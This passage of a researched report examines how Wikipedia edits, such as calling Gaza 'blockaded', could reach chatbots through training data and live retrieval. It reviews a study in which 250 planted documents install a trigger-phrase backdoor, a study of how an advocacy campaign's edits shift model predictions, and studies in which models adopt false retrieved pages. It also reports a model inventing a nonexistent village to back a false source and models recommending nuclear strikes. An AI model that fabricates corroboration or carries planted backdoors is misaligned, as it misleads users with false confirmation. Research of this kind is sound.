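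*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), a study of edits by animal-welfare advocates, states that Wikipedia is in nearly every major training collection and gets more weight than ordinary web text. Wikipedia did get extra weight in GPT-3's training, but not in the training of every recent model. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up 0.04% of the text available for Olmo 3 and the same share of its pretraining mixture. More than a third of their documents weren't used in pretraining.

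Much of the difference comes from the size of modern training runs. If *w* is a source's share of the mixture, *N* the total number of training tokens and *S* the number of tokens in the source, then the number of times the model goes through the source is

passes = *w* × *N* ÷ *S*

Olmo 3's mixture had 5.93 trillion tokens, and its encyclopedia text had 3.69 billion. To match GPT-3's 3% share, that text would have had to appear about 48 times. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, because the benefit of repetition falls quickly. Even if it had appeared seven times, the encyclopedia text would have made up only 0.44% of the mixture. Wikipedia grows slowly, so its share has to shrink as developers train on more text, unless they repeat it much more.

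Two recent studies of data mixtures are consistent with this. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the best number of passes through a small source rose as training got longer and fell as the source got bigger. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that the best share for a small collection of high-quality Wikipedia articles fell as training grew. These findings can both hold because if training becomes ten times longer and the best number of passes only triples, the source's best share drops to 30% of what it was.

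Developers can still give Wikipedia extra weight. In experiments for *Olmix* (2026), a system for choosing data mixtures, Wikipedia's natural share was 0.16%, and the optimised mixtures raised it to 1.2% or 1.8%. Kandpal and colleagues assumed that their smaller sources were high-quality and aimed for six passes through each per trillion tokens of training.

Wikipedia can play a larger role in training than its share of the pretraining text suggests, because later stages can use a higher proportion of text based on it. After pretraining Olmo 3, its developers ran a shorter stage called midtraining, with 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 3% of that text, or 3 billion tokens, consisted of synthetic questions and answers based on Wikipedia. The pretraining text included less taken directly from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, at 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the total.

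### Repetition beyond one article

Even with that addition, most of what Olmo 3 learned about Gaza must have come from elsewhere. Its pretraining mixture had about 1,800 times as much text from web pages as from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and those pages included news reports, campaign sites and blogs as well as copies of Wikipedia.

Suppose a training collection has 2,000 passages in which a writer could naturally call Gaza "blockaded". Of these, 1,800 are from news and other websites, and 30% of them use the word. The other 200 are from Wikipedia articles and copies of them. If all 200 use the word, it appears in 740 of the 2,000 passages, or 37%. If none do, it still appears in 540, or 27%. From these passages alone, a model would learn to use "blockaded" in roughly those proportions, so it would sometimes use the word even if Wikipedia never did.

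Models learn which words go with which kinds of text, so a question that sounds like an encyclopedia heading may bring out Wikipedia's wording more strongly than the overall percentages suggest. Experiments with inserted documents have shown that a small number of texts can also have a large effect when little else covers the subject.

Removing duplicates does little to stop this kind of repetition. "The blockaded Gaza Strip" is 24 characters long, far below the 500-byte minimum for removing repeated passages from Olmo 3's collection. If ten journalists use the phrase in ten different sentences, all ten sentences stay. The same framing would also stay if an editing campaign added it to ten Wikipedia articles in different words. If ten websites copied one article, however, only one copy might remain.

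Text that denies a claim also repeats it. News reports on genocide allegations against Israel usually include Israel's rejection of them, and the words "Gaza", "Israel" and "genocide" appear close together in each report. A model trained on these reports can learn that the claim is disputed, but it will also learn a strong association between the words. That association would exist even if editors had never renamed Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide".

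Cheng and colleagues noted that Common Crawl stopped copying the New York Times and removed its articles from recent archives over copyright concerns. When large newspapers are missing, free sources such as Wikipedia and Al Jazeera make up more of what remains, much as they do in search-based answers.

A model's answers also depend on the languages in its training data. Hebrew speakers usually call Israel's West Bank barrier a "separation fence", while a common Arabic name translates roughly as "racist separation wall". Training data in both languages includes each framing often, but mostly in separate texts. Some of what a model learns in one language carries over to others, but unevenly, so wording that is standard in Arabic may only weakly affect an answer in English. Olmo 3's developers filtered out non-English web pages, so most of that influence would be missing.

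### Training and later adjustments

Training takes less time than the preparation. For the largest Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the shorter stages after it took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 specialised processors, and post-training took another nine days. The developers estimate the cost at about $2.75 million, based on a market price for renting the processors.

Post-training can change how a model handles a contested subject without removing what it learned earlier. The Olmo 3 developers trained the model first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally rewarded it for good answers to practice problems. A computer can check the answer to a maths problem but not whether an opening sentence should call Gaza "blockaded", so for political questions the result depends on the examples and preferences the developer chooses.

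If the preferred answers attribute disputed claims to their sources, for instance, the model might learn to write that "a UN commission concluded that Israel committed genocide, which Israel denies". Its pretraining would still affect which organisations it names and which it puts first. Two companies' chatbots can therefore give quite different answers even if both learned the same association in pretraining.

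Developers can also add newer text by continuing to train an existing model. OpenAI did this with the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and a January 2025 update moved its cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. But a model may lose older knowledge as it learns new facts.

Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, trained a small model with 1.1 billion weights on sentences that Wikipedia's editors had added or changed between two snapshots. When the model was trained on these sentences alone, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the new material rose from 13.1% to 17.0%, but its accuracy on questions about the old material fell from 54.3% to 11.7%.

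The fall probably overstates how much the model forgot. Random guessing on the usual four-option questions would give about 25%, so a score of 11.7% suggests the model often failed to answer in the required form. A larger, 3-billion-weight model fell only from 50.2% to 43.0%. The small model's score recovered to 49.0% when old examples were mixed in on a schedule based on how well the model had retained them. Updating a model is therefore practical, but a careful developer will retrain it on some of the old text, including wording that Wikipedia has since replaced.

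### Release and withdrawal

The gap between a model's last training text and its release varies a lot. These dates come from the developers' own documents and announcements:

| Model | Latest training text | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | July 2025 | September 2025 | 2 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | March 2024 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 months |
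| Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) | December 2024 | November 2025 | 11 months |

The final Olmo 3 training run took only about two months, so most of the model's 11-month gap must have been spent on other work, such as preparing the text and running experiments. The delay was 32 months for the text in Olmo 3's separate Wikipedia copy.

A model can stay in use long after its training text is out of date. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after releasing it and more than two years after its data cutoff. Nobody can withdraw Olmo 3 in the same way, because anyone can download the weights and keep running them.

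If a developer collected its last training text just after the February 2026 edit and released the model 2 to 11 months later, the first models trained on "blockaded" would come out between about May 2026 and January 2027. A developer with a January cutoff would not include the word until its next model. If the first models to include it stayed in service as long as Claude 3 Opus did, they would be in use until some time between March and November 2028, even if Wikipedia's editors removed the word in the meantime.

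## Evidence that a small number of texts can change what a model says

Text can enter a model's training data without visibly changing its answers. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, and a typical Wikipedia edit adds a few dozen. The closest test of whether an editing campaign can still affect a model's answers is a June 2026 study of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians.

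### The Pro-Animal Wikipedians

Brazilek and colleagues examined 125 of the group's edits, on 115 pages. They report that the edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules, but deliberately give animal welfare more prominence. One edit describes a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. The campaign therefore resembles patient, rule-abiding editing of Israel–Palestine articles more than vandalism.

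The researchers measured the edits' influence in three ways. For the first, they used a method called TrackStar. It compares the adjustments that training on a passage would make to the model's weights with those that training on a question would make. In simplified form,

score = (*g*ₚ · *g*_q) ÷ (|*g*ₚ| × |*g*_q|)

where *g*ₚ and *g*_q are the lists of adjustments for the passage and the question. The score is close to 1 when both call for nearly the same changes to the weights, and close to 0 when the changes are unrelated.

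They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, using 36 pairs of passages. Each pair contained the campaign's animal-welfare section and a section on something else, such as the company's history, from the same article. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the campaign's sections took 68% of the top five places, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For 90 general questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, their share was 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

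TrackStar can score a passage that the model has never seen, so the 68% doesn't show that the edits had already influenced Llama. Some of the edits may have been made after Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, but the study doesn't give their dates. The 68% does show that animal-welfare passages and questions call for similar adjustments to the model, which is not very surprising.

The second method, MAGIC, estimates what would have happened if a passage had been missing from training:

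influence = penalty on the question without the passage − penalty with it

Retraining a model without each passage in turn would be slow, so MAGIC works backwards through one recorded training run. Brazilek and colleagues used it on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, which they fine-tuned (briefly trained further) on 236 passages. Half came from the campaign's edits and half were taken at random from other Wikipedia articles. They repeated the process five times with the passages in different orders.

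In all five runs, campaign edits made up all ten of the most influential passages for animal-welfare questions and between four and six of the top ten for the general questions. The researchers checked MAGIC's estimates by leaving out groups of passages, and the estimates ranked the effects correctly every time.

However, random Wikipedia passages are a weak baseline for the campaign's edits, because a passage about a warship or a football season would teach a model very little about caged hens. Each passage also had a small effect. On animal-welfare questions, the average influence of a campaign edit exceeded that of a random passage by 0.0028 to 0.0039. If the penalty is the usual average per token, that difference would move the probability of a correct token from 10% to about 9.97%.

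One edit, a section about a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from battery cages and a charity's later criticism of its slow progress, ranked in the top ten in four of the five runs. Politicians' brief position statements and scorecard ratings didn't consistently rank near the top. If the same is true of articles on the conflict, a paragraph with names, dates and findings would affect a model more than the word "blockaded" would. But the study compared whole sections and didn't test single-word changes.

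For the third method, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the campaign's passages and another on the random ones, then measured each copy's perplexity (lower is better) on both sets of text.

| Model | Animal-welfare text | Other Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on campaign edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on other Wikipedia text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

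The study emphasises the difference between 12.4 and 8.4, a drop of 32%. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the drop was 29%. Training on the campaign's edits raised the probability the model gave to the correct next token in this text from roughly 8% to roughly 12%.

The abstract describes the test text as "held-out", which normally means that the model didn't train on it. But according to the methods section, the researchers tested both models on the same two sets of passages they had used for training. If that is right, the 8.4 partly reflects how well the model remembered those passages, and a test on new animal-welfare text would probably show a smaller improvement.

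### Whether larger models have already absorbed the edits

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the 125 edits "have already shaped" how the most advanced models handle animal welfare. They accept that a passage's influence shrinks as the training text grows, but argue that it doesn't shrink by much. Their calculation compares a model trained on 15 trillion tokens with a small model trained on about 1 trillion. It assumes that the developer of the large model gives Wikipedia three times its natural weight and goes through the data three times:

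dilution = 15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

After allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that the real dilution is two- to fivefold, and say that their measured effects are large enough to persist despite it.

This calculation has the wrong starting point, because the measured effects come from fine-tuning on 236 passages, half of them from the campaign, rather than from pretraining on a trillion tokens. If each of the campaign's 118 passages were 200 tokens long and a large model were trained on them nine times, they would supply about one in every 70 million training tokens. The effect may shrink less than the share does, but the figure of 1.7 doesn't measure how much it shrinks. The threefold weight also doesn't hold for some models, such as Olmo 3.

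They also argue that news reports, trade publications and charities' websites contain the same facts, so the edits add to a larger body of text that pushes the model in one direction. This is plausible, but it also makes the campaign less important. If the trade press has already reported that a supermarket broke its promise on eggs, a model can learn about it without Wikipedia.

The researchers would have needed animal-welfare text by other writers to separate the two, which they acknowledge and suggest for future work. They also decided against using the articles as they stood before the campaign, because text on the same subjects would have made the two groups harder to tell apart. But a model would have learned from those earlier articles if the campaign had never existed, so that comparison matters most to anyone deciding whether to organise a campaign.

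The study also didn't measure what a chatbot says. A chatbot with lower perplexity on text about caged hens might bring up animal welfare more often, or it might only complete such sentences more fluently when somebody else brings it up. Post-training could then change how the chatbot behaves.

One of the three authors, Alexa Gnauck, belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and the paper recommends that other advocacy groups edit Wikipedia as a cheap way to influence AI. The authors disclose their affiliations and offer their models and data on request. Despite these weaknesses, the study is useful evidence that text from a real campaign can improve a small model's predictions on the campaign's subject while barely affecting its predictions on other subjects.

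### 250 planted documents

Security researchers have found much larger effects from documents written to manipulate a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a few planted documents. The planted documents caused a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. The work was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

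The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The attack worked on models of every size with 250 planted documents, but didn't work reliably on any of them with 100. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

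Earlier work usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text. By that logic, if the smallest model needed 250 documents, the largest would have needed about 5,400. But 250 were enough for both, which seems to support the idea that a campaign of 125 or 250 Wikipedia edits could influence a model of any size.

But the trigger phrase had no competition. Suppose a training collection has *m* ordinary passages where a certain word could appear, and *a* of them use it. If someone adds *k* passages that all use it, its new share is

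share = (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*m* + *k*)

Only the planted documents contain the trigger phrase, so *a* and *m* are both zero and the share is 100%, however much other text the developer adds. This is a simplification, since 100 planted documents also had a share of 100% and weren't enough. The model needs a minimum number of examples, but ordinary text contains no counterexamples.

Many passages about Gaza don't use the word "blockaded." In the earlier example, 540 of 2,000 passages, or 27%, used it independently of Wikipedia. Adding 250 passages that all use it would raise the share to 35%. If the collection were 100 times larger, with 54,000 uses in 200,000 passages, the same 250 would raise the share only to 27.1%. More training text brings more text about Gaza, so an editing campaign would have to grow with it to have the same effect.

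A campaign also has less control over the training text than an attacker, because it can't put 250 near-copies of one statement into Wikipedia without other editors noticing, and developers' software removes many duplicates. However, the attacker's gibberish appears only when someone types the secret phrase, while a small change in how a model describes Gaza could affect anyone who asks about it.

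Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training than to make them produce gibberish. In this experiment, the researchers measured the gibberish before the post-training that a commercial model goes through. They didn't try to change how a model writes about a war, which is yet another kind of task.

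The result probably applies best to subjects that few people write about. If a West Bank village has a short Wikipedia article and almost nothing else online, *m* is close to zero, and a false statement in the article could be most of what a model learns about the village. Editors pay far more attention to the opening of the October 7 article, but a model also has much more text from other sources to learn from on that subject.

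### How an odd fact spreads to other subjects

Added text can also affect a model's answers to questions that the text doesn't mention. The Google DeepMind study *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,320 short texts written by another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" or "haggis", with 110 texts per keyword. The texts ranged from plain true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to scrambled words.

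The researchers trained a model on one text at a time. They put the text into the stream of ordinary training data, in place of one of the eight examples that the model processed at each step, for 20 to 40 steps in a row. Then they gave the model the beginnings of unrelated sentences and measured how much more likely the keyword had become:

priming = average of (*P* after ÷ *P* before) over the unrelated sentences

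*P* is the probability that the model gives the keyword. If training raised the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio for that sentence would be 100.

One of the texts claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The effect was much weaker for sentences about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

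The researchers could predict how far a keyword would spread from the probability the model gave it at that point in the text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 spread to other sentences, while those above that level spread little. The pattern appeared in three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and after only three exposures to the text, spaced 20 training steps apart.

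By this measure, "blockaded" is unlikely to spread. Even if a model gave the word only a 1 in 100 chance of appearing before "Gaza Strip", that would be ten times the threshold. A hoax is more likely to spread because it usually contains a claim found in almost no other text. The threshold doesn't determine whether a model learns the original passage, though, and a model can learn a common framing of Gaza without applying it to anything else.

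The added text was also much more concentrated than a Wikipedia edit would normally be. Even with the wider spacing, it made up one example in every 160. In pretraining, an article appears among billions of documents, and the model may train on much other text before the article appears again. The result is therefore more relevant to updating a finished model with a small batch of new articles than to pretraining.

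Sun and colleagues also found two ways to limit the spread. First, they rewrote a text to lead up to its surprising word more gradually, which cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models. Second, they discarded the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. That cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, but the model still remembered most of what it had learned from the text.

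When the researchers put the texts in the model's input instead of training on them, the link between how surprising a text was and how far its effect spread was much weaker. A strange claim on a retrieved page may therefore be less likely than one in the training data to affect a model's answers on other subjects, even while the page is in the model's input.

### Death tolls in Hebrew and Arabic

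None of those experiments used text about a war. An older study found a pattern in what ChatGPT had learned about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, although the pattern can't be traced to Wikipedia. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, chosen at random from an academic database of violent events. They asked about each Israeli strike 50 times in Hebrew and 50 times in Arabic, and did the same in Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish strikes.

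On average, the estimates were 34% (±11 percentage points) lower in Hebrew than in Arabic. The gap between Turkish and Kurdish was 33%. *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (Kazenwadel and Steinert, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported 27%.

GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when the question was in the attacker's language. The 34% average gap excludes those answers. Counting them as zero deaths would have raised it to more than 50%.

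The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern. The attacker's language produced the lower numbers in both pairs, although Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic and Turkish has more than Kurdish.

The framing also differed when the researchers asked more generally what had happened in the Israeli strikes. The Arabic answers mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones, and child deaths six times as often. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

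Steinert and Kazenwadel found that the tolls in Arabic news reports agreed with those in the database, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was not repeating inflated numbers from those reports. GPT-3.5's estimates in both languages were higher than the reported tolls, but the Hebrew answers that gave a number were, on average, closer to the record. They think the model gave tolls from deadlier, better-known attacks, or running totals for a whole war, instead of the tolls for individual strikes. They couldn't check Hebrew news the same way because their archive didn't include it.

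This study concerns the training route, because GPT-3.5 answered from its weights. It suggests that a model can learn different accounts of the same war from text in different languages. It also shows how a model can get a death toll wrong even when the news reports were right. If the model's error comes from matching numbers to the wrong events, an editor who corrects a strike's death toll on Wikipedia may not correct the model's answer.

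The 34% figure is for GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4 and got a result in the same direction, but they used only ten strikes from each conflict, and GPT-4 is also obsolete. More recent studies of language effects cover other subjects.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to attack a defenceless opponent. In contested scenarios, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. With an English question and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five other models showed no language effect because they recommended a launch in nearly every condition. The language of the question can therefore still matter a lot in newer systems, depending on the model and the language it reasons in.

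Hebrew and Arabic also produced different answers in *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how models respond to women who describe controlling partners. Hebrew answers were among the most protective in the study, and Arabic answers were among the least. The researchers suggest that models process Hebrew more like English, so Hebrew answers benefit more from English safety training, while Arabic needs safety work of its own. If this hypothesis is right, some differences between languages come from post-training and have little to do with what Wikipedia or newspapers say.

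The same explanation could apply to the ADL's March 2026 test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which compared 800 answers in English and Persian about the Iran war and antisemitism. The Persian answers hedged on or missed antisemitic framing that the English ones rejected, according to Jewish Insider's *AI models more lax with antisemitism when engaging in Persian* (2026). The ADL judged the answers itself, and other reviewers might have judged them differently.

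### What a direct test would require

Training experiments have shown that adding text about a subject changes a model's predictions about that subject, and that a few hundred documents can create a new behaviour when nothing else in the training text contradicts them. None of these studies followed a real Wikipedia edit through pretraining and into a chatbot's answers, so it is only an inference that a few edits on a heavily covered subject such as October 7 change what a commercial chatbot says.

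Researchers could use an open training collection such as Olmo 3's to test whether one word in a Wikipedia article changes a model's answers. They would train two copies of a model on identical text, except that the October 7 article and all its duplicates would include "blockaded" in only one of the training sets. They would then ask both models the same questions without search and count how often each used the word.

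If the edit raised the word's use from 27% to 37% of answers, about 340 answers from each model would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a rise from 27% to 28% would take about 31,000 from each. The researchers would also need to train several pairs of models, because two models trained on the same text in a different order can differ slightly.

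## What a chatbot does when the live article contradicts its training

When a chatbot retrieves a Wikipedia article, the page sometimes contradicts what the model learned from older text.

In the earlier example, a model had learned the Gaza Health Ministry's July 2024 count of 38,443 deaths. If a user asks for the death toll in October 2025 and the chatbot retrieves an article with the new count of 66,288, the model can:

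- follow the page and answer 66,288
- keep the answer it learned, 38,443, even though the newer number is in its input
- report both numbers, ideally with their dates
- blend them without saying so, for example by writing that "more than 38,000" people had died by October 2025

An answer that blends the live article with training data is the hardest to catch, because its date is current and its number is still technically true. An edit to the live article changes the answer only if the model at least partly follows the page.

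### When models follow the page

Researchers usually study these conflicts by giving a model a page with an altered fact. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and dates from Wikipedia. Each model answered once without a page and again with one. When GPT-4o had answered correctly without the page and the page gave a wrong answer, it followed the page 60.8% of the time, kept its own answer 32.7% of the time, and otherwise gave a third answer. In the same situation, Claude Opus followed the page 31.3% of the time.

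Models were less likely to adopt an altered fact if it was far from their own answer. One question asked when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee in the US House of Representatives. The correct year was 1976, and GPT-4o's own answer was 1975. When the page gave the year as 1965, GPT-4o answered 1965, but when the page gave 1899 or 2053, it stayed with 1975. When the page gave 1987, GPT-4o answered 1977, which matched neither the page nor its earlier answer.

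Wu and colleagues also measured a model's confidence, using the probability it gave to the words of its original answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the share of answers that followed the page fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

Those models are obsolete, but newer ones also follow pages more readily when they have little knowledge of their own. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models short news-style passages that supported a false answer about a real event. The instructions warned that the passage might be wrong and told the model to give the answer it believed. GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 42.7% of questions about events before its data cutoff (January 2020 to April 2024) and 92.0% of questions about events after it (November 2024 to April 2026). The two sets of questions differed in topic and difficulty, which may explain part of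 the gap.

The October 7 attacks happened before GPT-5.1's training cutoff, while Gaza news from 2026 came after it. The model would probably be much less likely to reject a false edit about a recent event than one about the attacks. The boundary moves forward as developers release models with later cutoffs.

### The instructions a model receives

The developer's instructions can matter more than the model's confidence. In another condition, Lai and Huang told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also to base their answer mainly on it. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 74.8% of the older events, instead of 42.7%. The false passages were fluent and consistent, so checking them for obvious flaws would reveal little.

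The same instruction also reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer. A Gemini model both wrote the passages and graded the answers, and no human reviewed the grades. The passages also named no source, whereas the input to a chatbot's model usually shows that a page comes from Wikipedia.

A simpler experiment produced much higher rates. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, with no warning that it might be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely on their own knowledge for 100 of the questions, the rates fell to between 6% and 12%.

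The missing warning probably explains much of the difference from the 42.7% in *FutureBench*. The questions also differed, and many concerned obscure films and books that the models knew little about. GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of them correctly without help, so a model that followed the sentence wasn't always giving up a correct answer.

Models resisted the false sentence more when their original answer was already in the conversation. In that case, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the best known, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude's rates were similar, but Gemini's barely changed. A user creates a similar situation by asking a chatbot to search after it has answered from its training. The Hamas and October 7 articles would be among the best-known subjects, so a chatbot would be most likely to keep its learned answer there.

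Chatbot companies give their models instructions that most users never see. Because these instructions can differ, two products that use the same model and retrieve the same revision of an article could treat it differently. A company could also edit its instructions to change how much weight its chatbot gives to Wikipedia, without retraining the model.

### Hedged and blended answers

Chatbot answers often don't clearly follow either the page or the model's training. A second study, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), asked eight models to reason step by step about a source that contradicted their earlier answer. For obscure subjects, between 22% and 51% of final answers, depending on the model, matched neither the source nor the correct answer. These included hedges and answers that gave both versions, but also new errors, so the share that clearly gave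 both versions was smaller.

A model can also repeat a page's claim as if it were prior knowledge. Software flagged this in 3.6% to 15.2% of the 2,263 answers that followed the false source, depending on the model. Those rates are upper limits, since a manual review found that about 40% of the flags were mistaken. In one correctly flagged case, a false source placed The Hague in Douglas County. Llama 4 Maverick responded that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska, although no such village exists.

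If a chatbot did this with a disputed edit, its answer would look like independent confirmation of Wikipedia, even though the claim had only one source and the chatbot had invented the supporting detail.

### Several pages at once

Chatbots usually read more than one page, which can weaken the effect of a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four related pages to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the wrong answer 38.3% of the time instead of 58.2%. Claude Opus's rate fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%.

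*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that repeated claims swayed models, though less when the input contained documents on both sides. Models were also less likely to change their answer if they read evidence supporting it first. The largest Llama model in the comparison gave more weight to separate documents than to paraphrases of one document, but smaller models sometimes did the reverse. Some models could therefore treat copies of a Wikipedia article on other websites as several sources in agreement.

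*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues against any fixed rule that the page or the model should always win. It includes answers in which models faithfully repeated a forum joke and a satirical article. It recommends combining how often retrieved pages are right with evidence about the particular fact:

odds that the page is right = usual odds for such pages × strength of the evidence

Suppose that when a retrieved page contradicts the model's training, the page is right nine times out of ten, or odds of 9 to 1. If the model consistently gives a different answer without the page, and that consistency is three times as likely when the page is wrong, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the page is right. The chatbot could then state both versions and say which is more likely.

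That calculation works for a date, but "blockaded" doesn't have a correct alternative. A model can have learned that Israel blockaded Gaza and still describe the October 7 attacks without mentioning the blockade. Retrieving an article that uses the word then affects whether the model mentions the blockade, and the experiments with false answers don't measure that effect.

A model may also handle disputed subjects differently from famous but settled ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the published version of a 2025 keynote, predicts that disputed facts leave contradictory traces in a model's weights, which would make its answers less stable. If so, the model might follow a page about Gaza more readily than one about an equally famous film. Jeripity Venkata found that how often people edited a subject's Wikidata entry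 had no separate effect on how strongly models resisted text that contradicted their training, but tested mostly settled facts, such as who directed a film.

### Articles that have changed since training

A new version of an article can cause errors even when it still contains the answer. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, took Wikipedia passages from six reading tests and found edited versions in the articles' histories. They kept only the versions that still answered the test question, then compared the meaning of each with the Wikipedia text in each model's training data.

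Accuracy generally fell as the passages became less similar to the training text. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 answered 71.1% correctly with the most similar passages and 12.5% with the least similar. People who answered samples of the questions showed no consistent decline, so the edited passages hadn't simply become harder to understand.

The 12.5% score is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had removed every question that the model could answer correctly without the passage, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answer would get nearly all the remaining questions wrong. OLMo 2 may therefore often have kept its learned answer when the passage was unfamiliar. It may also have failed to give a clear yes or no. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

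For each 0.1 drop in similarity, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical, accuracy fell by about 8 points on one test that asks for facts from a single passage, but by only about 2 points on another that requires combining facts from several articles.

Adding "blockaded" to an article barely changes its meaning by this measure, so the study gives little reason to expect problems from a single-word edit. The study is more relevant to a heavily rewritten article such as "Zionism". A model trained on an old copy might misread the new one even without rejecting any of its claims. But the models tested had at most 13 billion weights, and the larger models behind commercial chatbots may handle such changes better.

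### Telling the two routes apart

A user can sometimes tell from an answer whether its information came from live retrieval or pretraining. If the answer includes an event from after the model's data cutoff, that information almost certainly came from retrieval. A citation is weaker evidence, because the model may cite a page without using it.

The model's own explanation helps even less. In Jeripity Venkata's second study, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions, yet their explanations were nearly as similar as when the answers agreed. The similarity scores were 0.784 and 0.817, where 1 means identical. Claude, for example, partly accepted a false claim that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki was a politician under one instruction and rejected it under another, after reciting the same facts about him both times. Researchers therefore have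 to control what the model reads.

Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, a joint project with the Persian-language fact-checking group Factnameh, shows how easily researchers can mistake the effects of a search tool for the behavior of a model. In early 2026, the researchers compared how six chatbots' models answered questions about Iran. They later discovered that OpenRouter, the service they used to reach the models, had used each company's own search for some models but an outside search index, Exa, for DeepSeek and Mistral. Some of the traits they had attributed to those two models came from Exa.

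They withdrew the results and ran the study again on 14 August 2026, asking 48 questions, 36 in Persian and 12 in English, twice each. In one condition, five models used their own search. In the other, seven models all used Exa, which searched the live web and could return different pages for different queries. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each answer without being told which model had written it. A score of 1 meant the answer agreed with the Iranian state's account, 2 meant it was balanced, and 3 meant it challenged that account.

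| | Own search | Shared index |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 7 |
| Answers | 480 | 672 |
| Gap between highest and lowest average score | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Overlap in cited sites when a question was repeated | 13–31% | 78–88% |

When the models shared an index, their scores were closer together, which suggests that much of the difference between them came from search. But both gaps are small, and 4% to 21% of questions received a different score on the second run. The two conditions also included different sets of models.

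The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. When the models used their own search, they scored 0.67 to 1.08 points lower on questions phrased in the Iranian state's vocabulary than on questions phrased in the opposition's. For three of the models using Exa, the gap reached 1.5 points, probably because searches using state vocabulary returned pages that used it too. A user who asks about the "blockaded" Gaza Strip may get an answer that repeats the word for a similar reason, whatever wording Wikipedia uses.

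The audit had no condition with search switched off, so it doesn't measure the training route directly. Similar scores on a shared index could also come from models that had learned a similar account of Iran. But an accidental no-search condition arose because Gemini searched for only 21% of the Persian questions, compared with 54% of the same questions in English, and answered the rest from its weights. So switching search on doesn't guarantee a search-based answer, and the chance of getting one can depend on the language.

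### Russian propaganda and gaps in search results

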